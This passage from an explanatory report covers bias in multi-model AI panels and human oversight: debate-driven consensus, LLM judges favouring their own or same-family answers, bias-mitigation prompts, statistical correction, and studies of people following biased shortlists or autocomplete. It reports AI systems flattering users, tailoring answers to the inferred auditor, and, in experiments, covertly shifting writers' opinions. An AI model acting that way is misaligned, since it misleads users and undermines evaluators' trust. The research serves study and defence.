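A program that answered "can't be determined" to every question would get a perfect score on this test. Debates and committees suit such questions because if even one model identifies the missing information, the others can switch to a safe answer. Ordinary text rarely has a safe answer. For example, a briefing on a congestion charge would be useless if it said that none of the effects could be determined. The selector had a further advantage because it was trained on the same kind of question that the test used.

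Du and colleagues left out the half of BBQ in which the text contains the answer. They acknowledge that a neutral answer may be unhelpful when the evidence supports a specific one, and that results from English questions about American stereotypes may not apply elsewhere.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested both halves in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B.

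| Method | Correct when the text lacks the answer | Correct when the text contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 91.9% | 86.8% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 89.8% | 76.7% |
| Debate between three copies of the model | 98.8% | 81.9% |
| One model arguing from three viewpoints | 98.6% | 87.1% |

Debate made the model more cautious even when caution was wrong, so some of the fall in bias on the ambiguous half probably came from the model giving fewer definite answers overall. Anyone testing a correction should include questions where the group difference is real and stated in the text.

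Debate can even create bias when there is no neutral answer to retreat to. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave models two options and no correct choice, such as whether Jane or John should take on a set of tasks. A formula from the physics of magnets describes what happened. In its simplest form, the group's position m, from −1 (all choose one option) to +1 (all choose the other), changes in each round to

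new m = tanh((J × m + h) / T),

where h is the lean each model starts with, J is the pull of the others' answers, T is the randomness of the answers, and tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and +1. Suppose the lean is slight (h = 0.05) and T = 1. With a weak pull of J = 0.5, the group settles at m = 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. With J = 1.5 it settles at 0.88, or 94 to 6. The change comes when J exceeds T, since each round then amplifies the lean faster than chance can break it up.

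In Okawa's experiments, debates with little randomness reached a biased consensus within a round or two and stayed there. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano building share portfolios converged on American companies. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek weakened the effect but did not remove it. As Okawa varied the built-in lean, three copies of one model ended between −0.7 and 0.5, while the mixed group ended between −0.5 and 0.2.

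So a debate can remove an error when one model has a reason the others can recognise as better, but if the models have only a preference, the debate may make it unanimous. Saving every model's first answer makes it possible to tell which happened. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) also recommends hiding which model wrote which answer, because models may defer to others or stick to their own earlier view.

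### One model with several viewpoints

The last row of the table above shows a method that costs less to run than a panel. A single model answers as a member of each of the two groups in the question, then as a neutral member of the public. For three rounds, each persona reads all the answers and revises its own. The model then drops the personas and writes a final answer. With this method, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 90.5% of the ambiguous half of BBQ correctly and 87.6% of the other half, compared with about 83% of each half when copies of the model debated.

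Those results show that contrasting viewpoints add something beyond repetition, but the study didn't include a panel of different models. Comparing BBQ scores across studies can't settle which approach works better either. On ambiguous questions, Chen and colleagues use the same measure as the simplified bias score, and their small model scored 0.028 with personas, well below the committee's 0.095. But it had scored only 0.078 on plain questions, so it was much less biased to begin with than the selected model in the other study.

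Giving one model several personas and combining different models probably have different strengths. Personas can bring out objections that a model has learned but doesn't raise unprompted. They can't supply a fact the model lacks, and if the model has firmly learned something false, all three personas will probably repeat it. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a group of different models produced more varied ideas than any of the single-model groups with personas. More varied ideas aren't necessarily more accurate, but they give a reader more to check.

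Someone also has to choose the personas. BBQ labels the two groups that matter in each question, but a residents' group writing about a road charge has to work out for itself that people just outside the zone have a stake.

### A further model as judge

A judge model reads the panel's answers and picks one or merges them. It can catch an error it recognises, even if every panel member made it. It tends to miss errors it shares with the panel, and it adds its own preferences, especially for text similar to what it writes.

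*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés. Models rewrote only the opening summary of each, so both versions described the same candidate, and then chose between their own version and the human one. The bias towards their own ranged from 68 to 92%, even with controls for writing quality. An applicant could therefore lose out by using a different chatbot from the employer's, or none. Simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than 60%.

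Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models did this, including those with some of the weakest answers. Hiding names therefore does not prevent the preference, and revealing them reduced it by only 0.09 of a position.

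AI judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no model judged its own text, but judges from four open model families still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Looking only at the Yi judge's own choices would have missed its bias, because it favoured Yi's answers no more than those of other families. But Yi's answers were the weakest, and the Yi judge backed them 49.7% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the other judges.

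Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, a larger problem than judges' preference for models from their own family. Judges can also favor unrelated models that share their blind spots. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own* describes research in which judges gave higher scores to models with similar errors, even after adjusting for real differences in performance.

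*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) disputes that self-preference is general. In its raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own texts 0.86 points above other models' texts, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. A judge's own texts may be better, so raw scores alone can't show self-preference. This objection doesn't apply to the medical results or the results on model families, because both compare different judges on the same answers. The size of the effect probably depends on the task.

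Sensible precautions for a panel are to take the judge from a company with no member on the panel, show it the answers in more than one order, and use more than one judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, groups of three different judge models cut the average bias of sentiment ratings by 28% and of toxicity ratings by 19%. Varying the other settings as well raised the cuts to 37% and 35%, which still left nearly two thirds of the bias.

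### Instructions against bias and their side effects

An instruction to avoid bias is easy to add, but its effect is hard to predict. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much changing "he" to "she" affected which occupation a model matched to the pronoun. For Llama 3 8B, the average gap was 27.8 percentage points. A direct instruction lowered it to 25.8, while asking the model to reconsider raised it to 29.6. A method that first replaces the sensitive terms with neutral placeholders cut it to 5.7, but with Mistral and Falcon models the same method left the pattern of bias across occupations almost unchanged.

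Asking models for reasons is no more dependable. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), doing so slightly raised the average disparity between groups of job applicants across 18 models, helping some models and harming others. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement that encouraged diversity reliably reduced bias. It also reports that asking for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone, which an employer would miss by looking only at the gap between men and women.

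Detailed instructions can work less well than short ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found a modest benefit from telling models to act as rational investors and none from giving them a four-step procedure for rational choice. Giving models the key findings of Kahneman and Tversky's research on irrational choices cut rational answers by about 29%.

Reducing one bias can also worsen another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran 160 experiments, each aimed at one of four biases (gender, race, religion or profession) in one of ten models. Their combined score falls when a model favours stereotypes or their opposites, or when it prefers irrelevant sentences to sensible ones. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks.

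The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and three of the four techniques changed the models' internal workings, which a ChatGPT user cannot do. The fourth, an instruction with examples, reduced stereotyped choices in 45% of runs. Large current systems may respond better. Even so, it makes sense to test again for age bias, racial bias and accuracy after correcting for gender bias.

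### Adjusting for a bias measured on settled cases

Of these methods, only adjustment is designed to remove shared bias, because it compares the systems' answers with a reference standard. Suppose a panel estimated the costs of 40 building projects that are now finished, and its estimates averaged 20% above the actual costs. Dividing a new estimate of €600,000 by 1.2 adjusts it to €500,000. The same adjustment applies whether one system caused the error or all of them did.

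The correction can only be as accurate as the measurement of the bias. If the 40 errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 25 / √40, or about 4 points, so the true bias probably lies between 12 and 28%. With five finished projects, the standard error would be 11 points, and the correction might make the estimates worse. Adjustment also does not reduce the scatter of individual errors, and it fails when the new cases differ from the old ones or the company updates the model.

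For yes-or-no verdicts the arithmetic is different. Say a model flags 240 of 1,000 news summaries as slanted. On settled cases it flagged 80% of the slanted summaries and 10% of the fair ones. If x is the true share of slanted summaries, then

0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.24, so x = 0.20.

The best estimate is that 200 summaries were slanted, of which the model caught 160 and missed 40, and that it wrongly flagged 80 fair ones. The adjustment corrects the total but cannot identify which summaries were wrongly flagged, so it is useful for a report on a newspaper's record but doesn't help the author of a particular summary. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a bias correction for judge models and confidence intervals that show how much uncertainty remains.

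Researchers can also adjust scores for a judge's favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with three judge models, estimates how strict each judge is, how good each model's responses are, and how much more lenient judges are towards models from their own family. It then reports scores with that extra leniency removed. Developers can correct bias within the model itself. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) measures how strongly models tend to apply a user's stored preferences where they don't belong, and subtracts that amount from an internal score before the model decides.

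Settled cases have their own biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts a judge model using human ratings, warns that the method inherits the limitations of those ratings and may not protect groups missing from them. A correction based on average error can also miss opposite errors in different groups. If a model underrates older applicants by 10 points and overrates younger ones by 10, its average error in a balanced sample is zero, and the errors appear only when the two groups are measured separately.

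Probabilities can be partly corrected without using cases whose outcomes are known. If a model gives a 60% chance of success and, when asked separately, a 56% chance of failure, at least one estimate is too high. Dividing each by their total lowers the chance of success to 60/116, or about 52%. This removes the tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names, which Cho and Koshiyama found in most models. It doesn't correct optimism, which can raise the estimate for success and lower the estimate for failure without changing the total.

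### When to correct and when to show the disagreement

A correction makes sense when there is a true value or an agreed rule and somebody has measured the bias on similar cases. Cost estimates, classifications and scores that change with an applicant's name can all meet these conditions. Readers should still see the original figure and the size of the adjustment, because they may have good reason to undo it if they know that a project is unlike the previous 40.

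When AI systems disagree about values, combining their answers hides a choice between those values. In the Swedish study, Grok favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models were close to neutral on average. The average of all six scores is about +0.18. A text matching that score would be mildly in favour, which is neither Grok's position nor the others', and it would not show readers that the systems disagreed. Stating the two positions separately and briefly, each with its best argument, would be more honest and hardly longer.

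Averaging can also hide real uncertainty about facts. The three revenue estimates for Aldermere's road charge average almost €19 million, but that figure doesn't show how much the revenue depends on exemptions. When a question has many valid answers, such as possible causes or remedies, voting discards the variety that makes a panel useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that no one model covered the range of valid answers best on every question, so merging the models' lists and deleting duplicates will usually work better than voting.

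Many answers need some claims corrected and some questions left open. In the Aldermere briefing, the residents can correct the claim that all the revenue would go to buses, because the council's resolution settles it. They should leave open whether cleaner air in the centre is worth 6% more traffic past two schools, and give the arguments on each side.

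## Whether people notice bias in what an AI system gives them

A person usually reads the result of comparing or correcting a panel's answers and decides what to do with it, so that person may be the last check on a bias that all the systems share. In experiments, people often report a political slant when asked to look for one, but they mostly miss bias in writing suggestions. Biased output tends to influence them whether they notice it or not.

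### Noticing, resisting and correcting

Suppose an AI system gives a manager a shortlist that favours one group of applicants. The manager may notice the bias, resist its influence, or correct it by producing a fairer list. A person can do some of these things without the others. A manager who ignores all software resists the bias without noticing it. Another may notice the bias but overrule the list more or less at random, and so produce a list that is no fairer.

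Each ability needs its own test. To find out whether people notice bias, researchers can ask them, ideally about unbiased output as well, since someone who calls everything biased would otherwise get a perfect score. Correction needs a reference standard that shows whether the final decision is better than the one the system proposed. Influence can be measured by comparing people's choices with and without the system:

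influence = (choices with AI − choices without AI) / (AI's recommendations − choices without AI).

An influence of 0 means people ignored the recommendations, and 1 means they changed their answers to match them. High influence is harmless when the recommendations are good. Over-reliance means following a system's answer when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it.

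### Following a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured influence in hiring. They gave people in the United States a job description, five résumés and four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student or ethnic associations signalled race. The researchers chose work histories that a separate group of raters had scored as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him. Each remaining selection had two candidates from one group and one from the other, which showed which group the participant favoured.

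Each participant made one selection without AI and then three with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, with one candidate from each group. Another was moderately biased, using either rates from tests of three real models or the reverse of those rates. The third was severely biased and recommended only the two candidates from one group. The results cover 528 people and 1,526 selections for 16 jobs, half of them well paid ("high-status") and half poorly paid. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the white candidates.

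| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

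Without AI, people chose fairly evenly. When the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its preferences almost exactly. With a severe bias in high-status jobs, they favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. By the formula above, the influence was (90 − 49) / (100 − 49), or about 0.8, so people resisted about a fifth of the bias.

That looks like strong automation bias, although the study's design made the recommendations easy to follow. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so people could follow a recommendation without seeming to choose a worse candidate. They might be more likely to reject a recommendation that passed over a clearly better one.

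The participants also had little chance to notice bias. A fair system that recommended two of four equal candidates at random would pick both from the same group one time in three, so a single severe shortlist is weak evidence of bias. Two in a row favouring the same group would occur by chance one time in 18, and three in a row less than one time in 100, but each participant saw only one. Wilson and colleagues did not report asking whether people had noticed the bias. Their result is best read as a measure of influence on reviewers who see only a few cases, as many managers do.

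A low opinion of the AI's recommendations only partly protected people from its bias. People who called the recommendations poor still favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 45 percentage points less often when a severely biased AI favoured other candidates. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, a severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by an average of only 4 points, but one that went against the stereotypes changed choices by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped bias was more obvious. If so, people are better at resisting biases they expect, but an AI system may also have biases they don't expect.

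Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. In this sorting task, reaction times are used to measure how strongly someone links, for example, a racial group with high status. Employers often use the test in training on unconscious bias. According to the paper's summary, taking the test first increased choices that ran against stereotypes by 13%, but the evidence for this is weak. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but no direct comparison between groups was significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices. Employers therefore don't yet have a good reason to rely on the test to make shortlists fairer.

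### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

An autocomplete suggestion is less visibly a recommendation than a shortlist is, because it appears in the middle of the user's own sentence while they are thinking about what to write next. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

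A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, March 2026), included two experiments with 2,582 people in all. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions.

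On a five-point scale, the group with autocomplete finished nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. This suggests that reading a finished answer, as reviewers do, changes people's views less than writing with the system does.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their views shifted too. Because these people chose to refuse the suggestions, they may differ from the control group in other ways. But the most obvious difference is that people who disagree with a suggestion are more likely to refuse it, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

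In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted their views towards the AI's position, while the control group's views did not change. Yet most of the people who received biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

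Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments fresher in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports a version of the last explanation. It reports that people who write with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. They may judge each suggestion sensibly and still never think of an argument the AI did not suggest.

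These experiments used a deliberate, one-sided bias and measured opinions soon afterwards. They don't show how long the shift lasts, or how large it would be with the milder slant of an ordinary AI product.

### What warnings change

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," the senior author, Mor Naaman, told reporters, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

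One likely reason is that a general warning doesn't tell people what to do. A writer who hears that an assistant is biased still doesn't know which suggestion to distrust or how far their own opinion has already moved.

Even people who notice a bias may not resist it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

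People who recognised the bias were no less affected by it on either task. This is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to recognise the bias. Those who spotted it may, for example, have talked to the chatbot for longer. Wilson and colleagues cite a contrasting 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people choosing between German and Turkish candidates relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias.

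Some warnings do seem to work. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment from the winter of 2025–26 in which AI systems were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. One group read a mild notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts at balance, with no mention of which side they favour. Another read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party the participant opposed, and a third also read about the political donations of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

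However, lower persuasion is a poor measure of whether a warning works. A reader who distrusts everything from ChatGPT will reject its sound answers along with the slanted ones. A useful warning would make people more sceptical of biased output than of unbiased output, and an experiment can only show this if it includes both.

People may also see a distortion and decide to keep it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. To readers who didn't know who had used AI, the AI-assisted writers seemed more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when the researchers made them aware of what it had changed. When the team trained models to reduce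 the objectionable distortions, users accepted the text less often. In such cases, more information won't solve the problem, because people prefer the biased version.

### When readers do report a slant

In contrast to these results, people readily reported bias in a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. The researchers collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and showed them, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 ratings.

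*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a smaller one in the models of seven. This agreement is the most convincing part of the study, because Democrats would have had little reason to report a left-leaning slant if people simply called their opponents' views biased.

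Several features of the task made a slant easier to see than in the other experiments:

- The researchers asked people to look for it, whereas the autocomplete users were busy writing an essay.
- Readers saw two answers to the same question, so a one-sided answer could stand out against a more balanced one.
- The questions were about familiar disputes, such as school vouchers and the death penalty, on which many Americans already know the arguments of both sides.
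- An answer in prose includes its reasons and its choice of words. A ranking shows only who came first, and its bias may appear only across many rankings.

The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these features matters most. The second feature is encouraging for anyone who runs a panel, since a panel makes it possible to compare answers side by side.

The study's size, about 7,500 ratings per model, also makes people look more perceptive than they may be individually. Suppose 52% of the ratings called a model left-leaning and 48% called it right-leaning. If the ratings were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points, and the lean would be beyond reasonable doubt. Yet an individual rating would match that result only 52% of the time, slightly better than chance. Pooled ratings can therefore be reliable even when individual reviewers are not, and most organisations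 have only one or two reviewers.

### Perceived slant and measured slant

When readers perceive a slant, the answer doesn't necessarily depart from a standard. Hall notes that users may find a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one slanted. When he and his colleagues instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. That is an improvement on a question of values, but on a question of fact the same words could make a settled matter look open.

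Ranking the models by readers' perceptions also gives a different order from ranking them by counts of one-sided answers. In both this study and the Washington Post's test, OpenAI's models ranked as the most left-leaning and Google's as the least. But readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning and DeepSeek's close to neutral, whereas in the Post's test DeepSeek leaned further left than xAI's Grok. The Post's models were about a year newer, so part of the difference may reflect real changes in the models.

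Researchers' measurements of bias can also be inaccurate. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their answers to the views they infer the questioner holds. If so, the left-leaning scores on standard questionnaires would partly reflect who seems to be giving the test, and an ordinary user might receive different answers from the same model.

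People can also mistake an AI system's agreement for neutrality. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in *Science* of 11 models that endorsed users' positions nearly 50% more often than other people did. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views. A reviewer who finds an answer balanced may want to check whether it merely agrees with them.

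Training doesn't produce a common standard either. In BABE, a collection of 3,700 news sentences that Spinde and colleagues published in 2021, trained raters marked which sentences were biased. Their agreement was only about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a single reviewer's verdict on a sentence depends a good deal on who the reviewer is.

### Judging text that someone else wrote

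A person reviewing an AI system's answer seems to have one advantage over the system because the person didn't write the answer. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether this helps. They asked participants to solve five logic puzzles and give an argument for each answer. Then they showed each puzzle again with an answer and argument attributed to another participant. For one puzzle, they told participants that their original answer had been different, and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's.

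About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They were also fairly discriminating:

| Participants who missed the switch | Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | Rejected their own argument for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 66% | 41% |
| Second experiment | 69% | 43% |

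In the second experiment, people first gave a quick answer and then wrote an argument for it, with a chance to change their answer. Across all participants, 17% of those who got the crucial puzzle wrong changed their answer, as did 13% of those who got it right. Writing an argument hardly helped people find their mistakes, but judging the same argument did help when it was presented as a stranger's.

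This is good news for anyone reviewing AI output, with two large reservations. The extra criticism led people to reject about two in five of their own sound arguments. The participants also believed they had given a different answer, so they were judging a conclusion they disagreed with. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research in which people examined an argument only superficially when they agreed with its conclusion, whoever had written it. Readers will probably judge an AI answer that fits their opinion as leniently as they judge their own work.

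People sometimes defer to a biased AI even after making their own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, but in only 0.3% of those where it agreed. When a person and a system share a bias, their agreement gives the person no reason to look again.

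People are also worse at seeing bias in themselves than in others, an effect that Pronin, Lin and Ross named the "bias blind spot" in 2002. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. The autocomplete users who denied that it influenced their thinking fit this pattern. Reviewers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an answer swayed them.

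It is not always clear whether a text counts as someone else's. A person who wrote the question, chose the best of five answers and edited two paragraphs may well feel like the author. That person has probably lost some of the distance that helped Trouche's participants, which a colleague seeing the text for the first time still has.

### Omissions

Omissions are harder to notice than false or loaded sentences, because readers have to recall the missing point themselves to see that an answer left it out.

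None of these experiments measured how many readers notice when a point is missing from an otherwise balanced answer. The nearest evidence concerns images. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people looked at pictures used to train a system that recognises emotions. In one, the pictures showed only white faces, both happy and sad. In another, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most participants reported no bias in either case. They began to notice it when they saw the system misjudge Black people's expressions.

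In one example from the slant study, readers do seem to have noticed what an answer left out. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility that executions deter crime. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning. But the answer also openly took a side, which may be all they noticed. The same omissions would be harder to spot in a text with no stated conclusion. American readers also know this debate well enough to notice when the usual counterarguments are missing.

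They have no such help on an unfamiliar subject. Fisher, Feng and colleagues chose obscure topics for one of their tasks, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In that task, 81% of the participants' opening questions asked what the topic was. Someone who relies on a chatbot to explain a dispute can hardly tell which objection it has left out. Even the neutral chatbot moved people of both parties towards the liberal position on topics that liberals usually support, so an answer without deliberate bias can still shape an opinion through what it includes.

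Omissions are harder to notice when reviewers see only the top of a ranking. Wilson's participants could at least read the résumés of candidates the AI had passed over. A manager who receives only the top ten of 300 applications won't find an applicant who was wrongly left out, however carefully they read those ten.

### What expertise and experience change

Professionals might be better than ordinary participants at resisting biased recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, and others had help from one of two kinds of AI system.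 The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly.

The researchers showed participants how much weight the system gave to each characteristic, and told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These disclosures made no difference to how often people followed the advice. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever system they had.

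Such a low figure is closer to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, than to automation bias, and the paper also describes it this way. But the generic system's discrimination still affected the professionals' choices. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic one. The generic system also biased their choices against Italians.

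Even a weak influence can bias the outcome if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose that reviewers choose between 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, each a man and a woman, and that the system always recommends the man. Without the system, the reviewers would choose men and women equally often. If they follow its recommendations 55% of the time, they select 550 men and 450 women. The women's selection rate is then 0.82 of the men's, just above the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. Someone watching a single reviewer would see them overrule the system almost half the time and would probably conclude that they were exercising independent judgment.

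The professionals may also have had a reason not to correct the bias. Their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by always following either system. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. Some of them may have understood the warning and followed the system anyway. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The incentives are one reason to expect the same in a real bank.

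The professionals' own preferences also affected the results, but no more with AI than without it. The paper stresses in its conclusion that people followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. That would happen even if they ignored the system, because someone who prefers German applicants will often agree with software that favors them.

General experience made little difference in the other studies. In the hiring experiment, previous hiring experience, familiarity with AI in recruitment, and implicit or explicit beliefs about race and status did not help predict how people responded to the recommendations. But few participants were recruiters, and this part of the analysis was exploratory, so it could have missed a modest benefit from real expertise. In the chatbot experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, people who said they knew more about AI were slightly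 less influenced, but the link was weak and their knowledge was self-reported.

A personal stake in the outcome made a clearer difference. The last of the Penn State experiments had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to notice the racial bias, often only when the pictures linked Black faces with unhappiness. As far as the account of the study shows, they had no more technical training than the others, but the error would affect them. Even so, most participants across the three experiments did not notice any bias.

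## What reviewers do when several systems agree or disagree

A person who asks several AI systems the same question can see how much their answers agree. In most of the experiments described here, people followed advice more when the advisers agreed, even when all of them were wrong. When advisers disagreed, people usually followed the advice less, but they became almost as reluctant to accept right advice as wrong advice.

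### One, three or five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested AI panels on 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdworking site. Each person made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants first made their own prediction from a short profile. They then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, one after another, and made a final prediction.

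Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, rather than a language model, though GPT-4o put the reasons for the tree's verdict into words. The researchers chose trees that each got 35 of the 50 cases right but failed on different cases. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time.

The comparison of panel sizes covers 260 of the participants. On income, people were right 70.6% of the time with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On dating, the median score rose from 64% to 68%. On reoffending, panel size made no significant difference. People did not do significantly better with five advisers than with one on any task, although the difference on dating was close to significant. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It gives no good reason to use five advisers instead of three, though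 it doesn't show that five are worse.

Three advisers probably helped because their majority was right more often than a single adviser. People showed little sign of becoming better judges of advice. When their first answer on income differed from the advice, they switched to the advised answer 54% of the time with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five, and these differences were not significant. Another 88 people received advice from three advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone, but these features changed neither their accuracy nor how often they followed the advice.

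### Unanimous panels and dissent

The split of the advisers' votes mattered much more than the number of advisers. To measure this, Tsuchiya and Baba looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's. Each question had two possible answers, so either the person or the majority was right. A perfect judge would always switch when the majority was right and never when it was wrong.

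| Income, three advisers | Unanimous | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority's answer | 84% | 44% |
| Switched when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |

With one dissenting adviser, people were almost three times as likely to keep a right answer against a wrong majority, but only about half as likely to accept a correction. Compared with a split panel, a unanimous one raised the share of people who ended with the right answer by 44 percentage points when the majority was right and lowered it by 39 when the majority was wrong. At those rates, the extra deference improves accuracy overall if the panel is right in more than 39 / (39 + 44), or 47%, of the cases where it contradicts the person. A panel of reasonably good advisers may well exceed that rate on ordinary errors, but it could easily fall below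 it if all its members share a bias that the person does not.

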